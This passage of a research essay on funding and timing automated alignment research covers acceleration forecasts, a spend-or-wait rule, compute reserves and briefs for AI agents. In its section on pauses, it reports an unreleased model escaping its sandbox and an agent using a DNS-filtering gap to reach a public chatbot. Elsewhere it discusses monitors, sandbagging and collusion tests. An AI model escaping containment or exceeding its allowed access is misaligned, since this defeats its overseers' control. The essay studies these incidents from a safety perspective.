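OpenAI's figures look more dramatic and are harder to interpret. OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before the later stages of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, 7.1 times as fast.

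The steep line could mean AI has begun to speed up OpenAI's basic research enormously. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together. On this account, the company fixed its problems, applied a backlog of human research and then used compute it already had. A single catch-up like this would make the line steep only temporarily.

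Two broader capability indices do not show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises METR's tentative explanation, which is that models differ in how well they use additional output, so models with the same loss can have different abilities. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, the later training in which a model learns from rewards. The loss data are therefore a reason to watch OpenAI closely, but a poor guide to when its models became useful for alignment research.

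### Has crunch time begun?

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. As Cotra describes it, the company meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and can plausibly attribute the change to AI automating research. She thought METR's findings showed that Anthropic had already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's mid-July models had crossed it. On November 10, in an amended filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

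The threshold concerns the speed of capability research, so meeting it doesn't show that AIs are good alignment researchers. The experiment by Chen and colleagues gives more direct evidence. In it, Claude agents reduced measurable faults in small models as well on their own as with human ideas. Crunch time has probably begun for alignment work that consists of running experiments against a clear measure, but nothing comparable has happened yet for deciding what to measure.

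Time horizons give a similar impression. A time horizon is the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR originally found that time horizons doubled about every seven months. *METR Time Horizons* puts the doubling time for more recent models at about three and a half months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. In March 2026, Africa estimated the frontier at about 14.5 hours, though a colleague thought this too high. On the recent trend he used, a doubling every 129 days, it would reach about 60 hours by early December, or a week and a half of work for one person.

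The 60-hour figure is an extrapolation, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities are getting harder to measure. Long tasks are scarce and expensive to test, and if a model completes nearly all of them, its time horizon could be any length above that of the longest task. Sixty hours or so is enough for an experiment that takes a week, but not for a research programme whose goals change as people learn more.

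### When AIs can do each kind of alignment work

Africa forecast this by type of work in March 2026. He asked how easily people can check a result, how well they can specify the task, how quickly the worker gets feedback, how much training data there is, and how many fields the task combines. He forecast roughly the following dates.

| Kind of work | Example | Africa's forecast | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
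| Specified technical work | Running a standard set of tests on a new model | Nearly full automation in 6–12 months | September 2026 to March 2027 |
| Well-scoped mathematics and theory | Proving a lemma when the proof strategy is clear | Perhaps 6–12 months after experimental work | March 2027 to March 2028 |
| Open-ended work within a field | Designing a new test for sycophancy | People can delegate much of the empirical work if recent trends continue | About mid-2027 |
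| Formalisation | Defining deceptive alignment precisely enough to test for it | About a twofold speed-up, but no step change for 18 months | Not before September 2027 |
| Strategic judgement | Deciding which research directions matter | Probably last | After September 2027 |

Africa made these forecasts before METR's findings, which pushed other forecasts much earlier. The AI Futures Project changed its forecast the most. *Desiderata of good problems to hand off to AIs* had used an earlier version of that group's model to estimate that alignment research would be automated in about 2031. The calculation was admittedly naive because it assumed that AI would need the same time horizon, 130 years of work, to replace alignment researchers as to replace the programmers at an AI company.

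That date no longer matches the project's own views. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AIs able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

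Several methods give dates in or near 2027. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does gives late 2027, and extending what staff report about their own speed-up gives mid-2028. Among runs of the full model that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027, but it was later when the runs also had to show a smaller speed-up in May 2026. These results support each other less than they seem to, since most of them depend on the same few measurements from one company.

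The previous forecast was also badly wrong. Lifland and colleagues had updated it less than three months earlier, and even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance to the acceleration they now think METR found. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher in AI control, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year. A model that underestimated the acceleration this much within three months could also overestimate it, so it would be unwise to set aside money for February 2027 alone.

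Alignment work may also lag behind the research these forecasts cover, because much of it is harder to score. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* looked for an earlier acceleration, around the time reasoning models arrived, and found one in three of its four measures. The exception used a test that gave models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI thinks the reason may be that developers had not focused reinforcement learning on such conditions. If so, types of alignment research that nobody trains models to do could stay slow while the general indices rise.

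### A rule for spending

Suppose a funder has a fixed sum for AI research labour. A dollar buys an amount V of research today, and this amount grows at a rate g per month as AIs get better and cheaper. Each month there is also a chance h that the opportunity closes and unspent money buys nothing, perhaps because the AIs have become too dangerous or a company has withdrawn access.

If the funder holds a dollar for a short time dt, the dollar will buy V(1 + g dt) with probability 1 − h dt. The expected result is about V(1 + (g − h) dt), which is more than V whenever g exceeds h. The funder should therefore wait until h exceeds g, then spend.

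If the research that a dollar buys doubles every six months, its growth rate g is ln 2 ÷ 6, or about 11.6% a month. The funder can then use an easier test, which is to wait if the opportunity has a better than even chance of still being open in six months. If the monthly risk of closure h is constant, the average time until closure is 1/h, and the test favors waiting when that average is longer than about 8.7 months.

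| Average time until the opportunity closes | Monthly risk h | Decision if g is 11.6% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 33% | Spend now |
| 8.7 months | 11.6% | No difference |
| 12 months | 8.3% | Wait |
| 36 months | 2.8% | Wait |

Cotra's estimate of one year is only slightly above the break-even point. If four months of that year have already passed, the funder should be spending now. Hobbhahn's range extends both above and below the break-even point, so it doesn't settle whether the funder should spend now or wait.

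Under this rule, the case for waiting also varies with the kind of work, and is strongest for routine experiments. If AI speeds up formalisation by only a factor of two over 18 months, g for that work is at most 3.9% a month. Waiting would then make sense only if the opportunity stayed open for more than 26 months on average, so funders should spend money on formalisation now, probably more on people than on AIs.

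A funder who followed the rule literally would spend nothing until one particular month and then spend everything, which would be a bad plan for several reasons.

Diminishing returns are one reason to spread spending over time. Suppose the amount of research grows with the square root of monthly spending, so that four times the money buys twice as much. Leaving growth and risk aside, $12 million buys about 3.5 units of research if spent in one month and 12 units if spent evenly over a year. With growth and risk included, the funder gets the most research by making spending in month t proportional to e^(2(g − h)t). For g of 11.6% and h of 8.3%, spending should rise by just under 7% a month, so the twelfth month gets about twice as much as the first. Even when the simple rule favours waiting, then, the best plan is to start spending immediately and increase it gradually.

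Checking results also takes time. Suppose each result needs three months of checking before anyone can use it. If the interval ends after exactly twelve months, work finished after month nine is useless, so the spending has to move earlier. If the risk is a constant 8.3% a month, the delay lowers the value of all spending by 22% but doesn't change the best time to spend. The real situation is probably in between, because the danger grows as models improve. People can also check only so many results a month, so a steady supply is easier for them to handle than a large batch at the end.

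The funder also doesn't know g or h. A funder might think the monthly risk is equally likely to be 3% or 20%. The average is 11.5%, almost exactly the break-even figure. If the opportunity is still open after six months, the probability that the risk is 3% rises to about 74%, and the average falls to 7.5%. It makes sense to spend part of the money now in case the risk is 20%, and keep part in case it is 3%.

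Starting too late can do more harm than starting too early. A funder who starts six months too early gets half as much research for the money but still has the results, while one who starts too late may get nothing. Starting early has other risks, however. Poor results from weak AIs take up reviewers' time, and people may build on them. A funder who declares an emergency too soon will also find it harder to get anyone's attention the second time. A small early programme avoids most of these problems, and the funder can learn from its failures, at little expense, which briefs need rewriting.

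### Warning signals

Only the AI companies can see much of what determines U and D, so Cotra wants them to publish more. In the interview with Wiblin, she asked for their highest internal benchmark scores at fixed intervals, such as every three months, not just when they release a model. A company might otherwise use a much stronger system internally for months before outsiders heard of it. Besides the share of code changes that AI both writes and reviews, she would also like staff surveys on how they use AI and how much faster it makes them, and the results of any randomised trials in which some staff or tasks get AI help and others don't.

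She doubts that benchmarks alone would make anyone sound the alarm, because each time models reach the top scores, researchers create a harder benchmark. The clearest signal is that a company is making discoveries faster than before, but that signal comes very late.

METR's investigation was largely a search for that signal, and it came late. The faster pace dates from October 2025, but METR didn't publish its estimate until November 2026. A year that began with the acceleration would already have ended. METR doesn't think AI was the main cause at first, so the relevant delay may be shorter, but it would still have taken up a large part of Cotra's year.

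In August, Anthropic told the public less than it knew about how much AI was speeding up research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it thought an overall factor above two was plausible, although its central estimate was slightly below two. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private version implied a factor of 1.97. Someone who planned to release reserved money at a factor of two would have held it back because of the public version's wording.

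The investigation also did not establish how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, which matters a lot for handoff. METR had planned to check this, but Anthropic dropped that part midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. Outsiders can now say roughly how much AI has accelerated Anthropic's research, but not how much of the gain has gone to safety.

Until companies publish more, funders need triggers that don't depend on any single number. One trigger might be a doubling of measured progress at any large developer. Another might be a successful trial of AI systems on the funders' own briefs, which would directly test how useful the systems are for alignment and produce results that nobody could redact. Funders should decide in advance how much money to release at each trigger, because debating whether crunch time has begun could easily use up a month of it.

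### Whether pauses gain time

A pause lengthens the interval if it delays dangerous AI while alignment research continues. OpenAI halted frontier training twice in 2026, but neither halt was a good example of such a pause.

The first pause came after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment where it was supposed to run. OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). Axios reported a two-week pause in some of the company's reinforcement learning.

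The second pause began after an incident on September 20. The Beijing newspaper 北京商报 reports in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that an agent with an information-retrieval task found a gap in the filtering of domain-name lookups and used it to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. The company stopped training and evaluating its newest models and halted any use of them with tools. It abandoned the affected training run and planned a new one with more alignment measures. The pause ended on October 1, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

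Together the halts lasted about 25 days, and the first was only partial. They gave OpenAI time to repair its containment, and the company said it would not resume until it was confident that it had additional safeguards (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). But an automated researcher needs tools to run experiments, so the September halt also stopped OpenAI's newest models from doing alignment research. A pause designed for handoff would stop the training of stronger models and keep the existing ones working, provided the company could contain them.

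A single company's pause also gives its competitors time to catch up. D depends on whichever developer gets there first, so the leader can delay it only by the length of its lead. Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, but Siddiqui (2026) notes in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that agreement might be difficult.

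Pachocki has proposed a more regular arrangement, in which developers would adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes shared measures on behalf of Anthropic and publishes the company's own loss curve, but points out that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. According to Lorica, a limit on pretraining would therefore give companies a reason to get more capability from reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. They could also use the time to find better training methods. If a six-month limit gave them four months' worth of such improvements, it would delay dangerous AI by only about two months.

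OpenAI also argues, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026), that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A run would stop until the evidence was available, so how long it was delayed would depend on how quickly safety research could supply that evidence. The effect of the requirement would also depend heavily on who judged the documentation.

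Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that China could probably steal the recipe for training one. During such a pause, nobody would train better models, so g would fall close to zero, apart from any drop in the price of running existing models, and a funder would gain almost nothing by waiting. The funder should therefore spend the reserved money as soon as the pause begins.

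## Reserving compute and access to models

A funder who has worked out when to spend also needs the right resources to be available. Automated alignment research requires money, capacity to run AI agents, chips for the agents' experiments, and permission to use the strongest models, and plenty of one doesn't make up for a lack of another. Customers usually buy capacity to run agents from a developer by the token (the small unit of text that a model reads or writes). Experiments need chips because an agent with a new idea for making models honest, for example, has to train a model to test it. Only the developers of the strongest models can give permission to use them.

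A university with a thousand chips but no such permission would have to rely on weaker agents to design its experiments. A funder with permission could get good proposals but couldn't test them without chips. The large AI companies have all four, while outsiders mostly have money.

### The case for buying AI labour

Philanthropists may soon have more money for AI safety than human researchers can use. One estimate from early 2026 put the amount potentially available at almost $100 billion, mostly from people connected with Anthropic. Another was about $40 billion. Safety non-profits were spending about $1 billion a year.

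Hiring more people would be a poor way to spend the rest. The best projects already had funding, so an additional grant did several times less good than the average one, and doubling the rate of spending would roughly halve the value of an additional grant. If that value kept halving with each doubling, the last dollar spent at $32 billion a year would do about 3% as much good as an extra dollar does now. AI labour might avoid much of this decline, because a funder can buy more of it without recruiting anyone. At that scale, it would still be the better purchase if it did a tenth as much good per dollar as an additional grant does today.

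The same analysis described this as very uncertain, because AI labour could be important and there might still be no good way to spend $10 billion on it. It also advised philanthropists to spend more now. If a lot of money will arrive later, a funder should take the good opportunities before it does.

Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, and the Associated Press, in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, put its value after the first day at roughly $1.75 trillion. The sum on paper is therefore probably larger than the early estimate. But that estimate assumed that Anthropic's investors, staff and founders could not sell freely until about six months after an IPO, which would be May 2027. Some of the forecasts that Lifland and colleagues considered have a superhuman AI researcher arriving in February 2027. If those are right, much of the money will become available after the period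 people wanted to save it for has begun. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, linked a further $40 billion a year to two such IPOs.

The figure of $1 billion a year is already too low. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) reports in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. Some of these grants cover several years, so recipients won't spend all of it in 2026. Still, one funder now commits about as much in a year as the whole field recently spent.

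Coefficient Giving encourages its strongest grantees to ask for larger compute budgets. It has given more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, which works on AI control, and $68 million over three years to Epoch AI. Its largest AI safety grant is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that wants to partly automate alignment theory. Resolution will receive a base of $108 million and up to $52 million more depending on its hiring and compute needs. It plans to buy tokens for AI reasoning and chips for small and medium experiments, but won't do large training runs. The conditional $52 million is a modest example of reserved compute, since the funder has already agreed to provide it and Resolution can wait to spend it until it has a use for it.

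Coefficient Giving says its main constraint is its staff's time. AI labour would relieve that constraint only if deciding what to buy took much less work than an ordinary grant does.

### Investments, contracts and owned chips

A funder can hold money and buy compute later, or secure the compute in advance. Another kind of reserve is a quota inside an AI company, which the company provides and a funder can't simply buy.

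| Form of reserve | Cost before use | What it secures | What would break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invested funds | None, and they may grow | Money | A crash, compute prices rising faster than the investments, or developers refusing to sell |
| Advance contract with a cloud provider | Payment for the chips, used or not | Chips for experiments and for agents built on downloadable models | A provider that breaks the contract, or chips that become outdated |
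| Owned hardware | Chips, a building, power and staff | The same, with the least reliance on others | Age, late delivery, or a physical or legal seizure |
| Quota inside an AI company | Revenue or capability research that the company gives up | Potentially all four resources | Managers who change their minds or count other work as safety |

In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson make the case for investing money and then spending most of it during the intelligence explosion, when AIs could substitute for people. They think a philanthropist who expects transformative AI could plausibly earn 10 to 100 times the original investment. They consider the case much weaker for small donors.

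Compute may become expensive at the same time. Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who writes a newsletter on AI, reports an argument by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. If one H100, a widely used AI chip, could run the equivalent of a human software engineer, Patel thinks it should rent for more than $250,000 a year, or 15 times its current spot price. That implies a rise from about $1.90 an hour to $28.50. Cash held through such a rise would buy 93% less compute. AI shares that rose tenfold over the same period would buy a third less, so they are a partial hedge against the price of compute.

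AI stocks are a rough hedge, though. *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (Terrats, 2026) reported that Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price within a week of the flotation, but by December 4 they were about 45% above it, according to Fortune. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Austin Chen (2026) asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose around 80% of their value within two years. Claude told one commenter on a draft 10%, but the commenter would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that the large safety funders all depend heavily on AI wealth. If so, a crash would shrink all their reserves at once. Another commenter thought this might be tolerable because the money would be worth less if AI had stalled. That is right for a fund meant only for an intelligence explosion, but a crash would be a problem for a funder who also pays researchers' salaries from it.

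Carol N (2026), in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, objects to waiting even if the investments do well, because future donors already hold AI shares too. A donor with $1 billion might provide half of this year's philanthropic funding. If the donor waits until that money becomes $10 billion, the $100 billion a year that other people are waiting to give will have grown to $1 trillion a year, and the donor will provide 1% of that year's funding. MacAskill had suggested in a draft that a large donor might give away 5% of their philanthropic budget before the end of 2029, while Carol N suggests 30–50%.

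This calculation measures a donor's impact by their share of total giving, which makes sense if donors are competing for a limited number of good projects. But if AI labour can absorb very large sums, as MacAskill and Davidson expect, the donor's $10 billion still buys a lot of research however much others spend. The calculation is therefore least convincing when applied to AI labour, which is what the handoff strategy would buy.

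Carol N also argues that organisations need calendar time to learn how to spend, which applies to AI labour as well. MacAskill similarly worries that giving money away well at scale may require real-world lessons that no amount of AI thinking can speed up. A funder that has never run a $10 million programme of AI research would probably waste much of a $1 billion one.

An advance contract protects against price rises if the provider honours it. At $1.90 an hour, 1,000 H100s cost about $17 million a year. At Patel's price they would cost $250 million, so a provider bound by the old price could gain $233 million by breaking the contract and renting the chips to someone else. The penalty would have to be close to that to deter this, and few providers would agree to one that large. The biggest cloud companies also develop AI or have invested in companies that do.

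Owning the chips removes that danger but requires the funder to buy early. According to Epoch AI, larger clusters take considerably longer to get from the start of the project to first use, so nobody could build a large one after crunch time had begun. The Center for AI Safety's *Compute Cluster* describes a smaller cluster of 80 A100s, an older chip than the H100, which the organisation lends to safety researchers for free. Such a cluster can't run Claude or GPT, because their developers don't release the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It can run downloadable models, and no company can withdraw a model once researchers have downloaded it to their own machines.

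### Will outsiders be able to buy the strongest models?

In the discussion of Nesov's post in 2025, John Wentworth expected outside researchers to have little trouble getting access to models. He argued that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta all had plenty of compute, and that outsiders could use a company's best model if even one of the five sold access to it. He also thought it made economic sense for some companies to develop models and others to find uses for them, and saw no reason for this to change as models improved.

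Lucas Teixeira replied that companies do have an advantage in compute, and that once AIs could do the research, companies would put more of their compute into their own projects than they sold to the public. Outsiders might still get some, but the outcome depends on how fast alignment advances compared with capabilities, so researchers would still have to persuade company leaders to pursue their work. Wentworth doubted that compute would limit alignment research at all. That may be true of deep theory, but it is less plausible for experimental work like that of Chen and colleagues.

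Another reader suggested that companies might stop selling their best models for other reasons. A model might become very useful for cyberattacks while users could still bypass its safeguards, or a company might earn more by using the model to start its own businesses. Less drastically, a company might sell only to large customers it had vetted.

The cyberattack prediction came true in 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. In April, thezvi described in *OpenAI #16* how Anthropic worked with leading security companies to fix them. Anthropic did not put the model on general sale. OpenAI has also used unreleased models internally, including the one that escaped its sandbox. Wentworth was right that companies would keep selling very capable models. Resolution, which argues that frontier systems can now make real progress in alignment theory,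 is relying on this. But in 2026 the strongest models were available only to their developers and selected partners.

Anthropic restricted Mythos because of its hacking ability rather than to save compute, so the case doesn't test Teixeira's argument. But the reason makes little difference to an alignment researcher who can't get the model.

The gap matters more the faster models improve. On METR's recent trend, time horizons double about every three and a half months, so a model three months behind the best one would manage tasks about 55% as long. If progress became four times as fast, that figure would fall to 9%. The same reader made this point without the numbers, and hoped that a sympathetic company would get to the front of the queue for the next research-level models and share them with a range of trusted alignment researchers. Anthropic's arrangement with the security companies shows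 that developers will agree to something like this. Alignment researchers would want an agreement that also covers future models, so that they don't have to negotiate again during crunch time.

Governments could also require access. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes that companies use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers. Alternatively, it proposes that companies wait at least nine months after training a model before using it for AI research. The project expects this second rule to lead companies to sell models publicly before using them for research internally, so outsiders would no longer be behind. The project intends both ideas to slow AI development and calls them tentative.

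If researchers lose access to proprietary models, they will have to use models with downloadable weights. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on such models, which is enough for a small project but far less than the handoff strategy would need.

### What companies have promised

OpenAI's promise of compute to its Superalignment team was the most specific that any large developer has made. In July 2023 the company pledged to give the team, over four years, 20% of the compute it had secured by then. Fortune (2024), citing about six people familiar with the team's work, reported that OpenAI never did so. The company's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, even though the team's total compute never came close to 20%. Tech Brew, summarising a 2026 New Yorker investigation, put the team's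 share at about 1–2%, on the oldest hardware.

The pledge was also hard to enforce because nobody had defined it. Quartz reported that, according to one of Fortune's sources, OpenAI had never settled whether the team would get 20% each year for four years or 5% a year. A team that received 5% in a year could therefore have been getting either its full share or only a quarter of it.

Cotra complained to Wiblin that no company had promised a particular share of its AI labour, and this still appears to be true. On September 29, 2026, six American companies signed a White House accord that Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe as a set of voluntary safety commitments. Seven weeks later, ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, was still asking companies to promise a share of compute. The best public model scored 169 on the Epoch Capabilities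 Index (ECI) at the time of the hacking incident that ptd uses for comparison. ptd calls 25% obviously insufficient for systems that score 205, but thinks companies might accept it and that it would set a precedent.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how they allocate compute, and includes a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), safety work took about 6% of the company's AI research and development compute between July 13 and 20, and research driven by AIs took about 12%. The figures don't show how much of the AI-driven research was about safety, which is what Cotra wanted to know. They also cover only one week, and Anthropic has not promised to keep safety's share at 6%, though it plans to let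 outside evaluators monitor such figures.

OpenAI reports that its new safety monitoring adds about 20% to compute costs (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). A company could use that much compute to monitor its models and still do no new alignment research, so a quota that counted monitoring could produce very little of the research that the handoff strategy needs.

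The AI Futures Project proposes that governments require a minimum share of all compute to go to safety research, starting at perhaps 5% and rising to 25%. Companies could use this compute for their own safety research or donate it to outside non-profits. The project doubts that a regulator could separate safety from capability research, so companies would have to publish the results and most of the code. A company that used this compute to improve its models would then also help its competitors. But companies may keep their most advanced methods out of the experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the research less relevant to their real systems.

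Somebody would also have to check the totals. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log the chip-hours, type and user of every workload. Dean and Larsen argue that a basic log would not hold up against companies trying to cheat, but that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, the audit could detect a serious shortfall from a 25% quota but could hardly verify that a company had met a 5% quota.

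The compute for a quota has to come from either customers or capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares the two sources in an economic model in which a regulator limits how much service customers lose. In the main version, taking compute from customers and using it for safety early on cuts the probability of catastrophe from an assumed 75% to 51%, or from an assumed 25% to 14%. Cutting capability research as well lowers the probability by at most one more percentage point. The model also implies that a company loses little by committing a fixed share of compute before it knows how productive safety research will be, unless the research also advances capabilities. This counts against the argument that it is too early to set the size of a quota.

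Taking the quota from customers complicates the rest of the strategy, because independent safety researchers are customers too. Resolution could be left with less to buy while the company's own safety team got more. Donating part of the quota to outsiders, as the AI Futures Project would allow, would avoid this.

### What $100 million would buy

A funder with $100 million, somewhat less than Resolution's full grant, could spend half on running agents and half on chips for experiments. Agents in the trial by Chen and colleagues cost about $4 an hour, and Patel's comparison implies $1.90 an hour for an H100. At those prices, the first half buys 12.5 million agent-hours, or about 1,430 agents running continuously for a year. The other half buys 26 million H100-hours. A small experiment using eight H100s for a week costs about $2,550, and a large one using 512 for two weeks costs about $327,000.

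| Situation | Agent-hours from $50 million | Small experiments from $50 million | Or large experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current prices | 12.5 million | 19,600 | 153 |
| Prices triple | 4.2 million | 6,500 | 51 |
| Prices rise fifteenfold | 0.8 million | 1,300 | 10 |
| Access closes, and weaker agents need four times as many hours | Equivalent to 3.1 million | 19,600 | 153 |

The last row assumes that the experiments use downloadable models, which outsiders would still have. The fourfold penalty is only an illustration, and for some work no number of hours from a weaker agent would be enough. If prices tripled and access also closed, the money set aside for agents would buy the equivalent of about one million hours, or 8% of the original amount.

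Half of a $10 billion budget would rent about 300,000 H100s for a year at today's price, but an order that large would push the price up. Much of the money spent on agents would also go to the companies developing the most dangerous systems. These are good reasons to take doubts about spending $10 billion seriously, but they matter much less at $100 million.

The table omits the cost of the people who check the work. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers, one hour of checking for every hundred agent-hours raises the cost of an agent-hour from $4 to $5.50. One hour for every ten raises it to $19. In that case, $50 million pays for only 2.6 million agent-hours and about 130 full-time reviewers. Tripling the price of AI would then reduce the amount of checked work by only 30%, because most of the money goes to reviewers. A funder who expects to need that much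 checking has more reason to start recruiting reviewers now than to worry about the future price of compute.

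## Choosing problems and writing the briefs

A funder with chips and access to models still has to tell the agents what to do. In *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, Hobbhahn gives three reasons not to just ask a very capable AI to "solve alignment". Nobody would have good grounds for trusting the AI, and the request could irreversibly hand a lot of power to a misaligned system. The request is also very abstract, and a more specific one would be more likely to get people what they want. Finally, the AI might return a plan too complicated for people to judge unless they had already thought hard about how to recognise a good one.

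A written brief doesn't make an AI trustworthy, but it helps with the other two problems, because its author has to decide beforehand what to ask and how to judge the answer. Hobbhahn suggests that some researchers write up projects instead of carrying them out, which would get these decisions made early. The result would be something like Anthropic's list of project ideas for researchers in its Fellows programme, except that the first sufficiently capable AI would do the projects.

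Suppose a project takes a researcher six months and a good brief takes two weeks. The researcher could write about a dozen briefs in the time one project takes. If agents later complete a quarter of them properly, the researcher gets three results instead of one, though they arrive later. If nobody ever runs the briefs, the six months produce no results. Hobbhahn thinks writing briefs instead of doing projects suits research that many agents can do in parallel better than research that has to be done in sequence. The fifth brief in a sequence is hard to write before anyone knows the result of the fourth.

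### Known procedures and new research

Hobbhahn distinguishes pipeline automation from research automation. In a pipeline, AIs carry out a procedure that people have already designed, such as trying a standard set of attacks on each new model, and adapt it a little to each case. In research automation, AIs also come up with the ideas, such as a new kind of attack, and find out whether they work.

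A developer can build a pipeline before the model that will run in it exists. Hobbhahn's example is a system in which a trusted model monitors a more capable one. The developer prepares tests for collusion between models, a way to detect sandbagging, tests for serious misalignment, and a queue of safety tasks. When the new model arrives, the developer checks that it isn't sandbagging, and establishes either that it can serve as a trusted monitor or that a smaller trusted model can monitor it. After the misalignment tests, the model starts on the queue. Hobbhahn compares this to coding tools that get better on the day a new model comes out, because everything else is already in place.

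People can write a manual for a pipeline and reuse it for many models. Research needs a brief instead, because nobody knows the steps yet. In 2025 Hobbhahn thought existing models could already run many safety pipelines, but he was much more sceptical that they could do research. Results from Chen and colleagues have since made part of that scepticism outdated, at least for research with a fixed measure of success.

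Both kinds of work occur within a single field. In interpretability, trying several variants of an existing method takes little more than competent execution, so agents could do it early. Improving one step of a method and comparing it rigorously with the old version needs a well-scoped brief. Hobbhahn expects entirely new approaches to be much harder to automate than a typical capabilities project. The best way to prepare for that work is to settle how to evaluate a new approach, which he says people have struggled with for about five years.

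### Five criteria for choosing problems

*Desiderata of good problems to hand off to AIs* sets out five ways in which research problems differ as candidates for handoff.

Problems differ in how easily people can be misled about their progress, which the post calls how "epistemically cursed" a problem is. Its example is the boom in interpretability a few years ago. Researchers could explain perhaps 40–60% of some behaviour in a model and get very interesting-looking results, but the things that matter for safety might only show up when an explanation covers 99% or more. People didn't understand the problem well enough to see how little they had settled, even though the results weren't wrong and nobody had sabotaged them. A thousand agents could repeat that mistake much faster.

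A problem also suits handoff better if many agents can work on it in parallel. Take a programme with 100 weeks of work, of which 10 have to be done in sequence. With 90 agents working at human speed, it takes 11 weeks. If 50 of the weeks are sequential, the programme takes at least 50 weeks at that speed, however many agents work on it. Faster agents would shorten both programmes, but adding more agents helps mainly with the first.

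A problem that many teams can work on in parallel may still not split into short tasks. A hundred teams could build a hundred test environments at once, but each environment might take weeks. Agents can take on a project made of two-hour tasks much sooner than one whose smallest piece is a month's work.

Another criterion in the post is how directly the research bears on aligning superintelligence. Some agendas try to solve a harder problem than necessary. For example, one hypothetical team might try to prevent scheming by making a model robust to every kind of hostile input, while another uses interpretability to find the parts of the model that hold its objectives and makes only those robust. By the post's reasoning, the second team would probably finish much sooner, given equal help from AIs.

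The fifth criterion is whether AI companies will see the value of the work, since they will probably direct most of the AI labour. Infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of how an agent should reason when none of its hypotheses fully describes the world, might be the best route to alignment, but companies would still be very unlikely to assign all their automated researchers to it. The post suggests looking for related work that companies would find easier to support.

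Three example problems rate very differently on the criteria. The first is improving the monitors that watch coding agents for sabotage. The second is explaining a model's dishonest answers from its internal activity. The third, from agent foundations, is ontology identification, which means locating the things people care about, such as somebody's health, within an AI's representation of the world. That representation may be very unlike ours. The entries below are rough judgements.

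| Criterion | Monitors for coding agents | Explaining dishonest answers | Ontology identification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of being misled | Moderate. Researchers know where they planted sabotage, but real sabotage may look different | High. A partial explanation can be very convincing | High for definitions, low for proofs |
| Parallel work | A lot | A lot | Little until someone finds a good definition |
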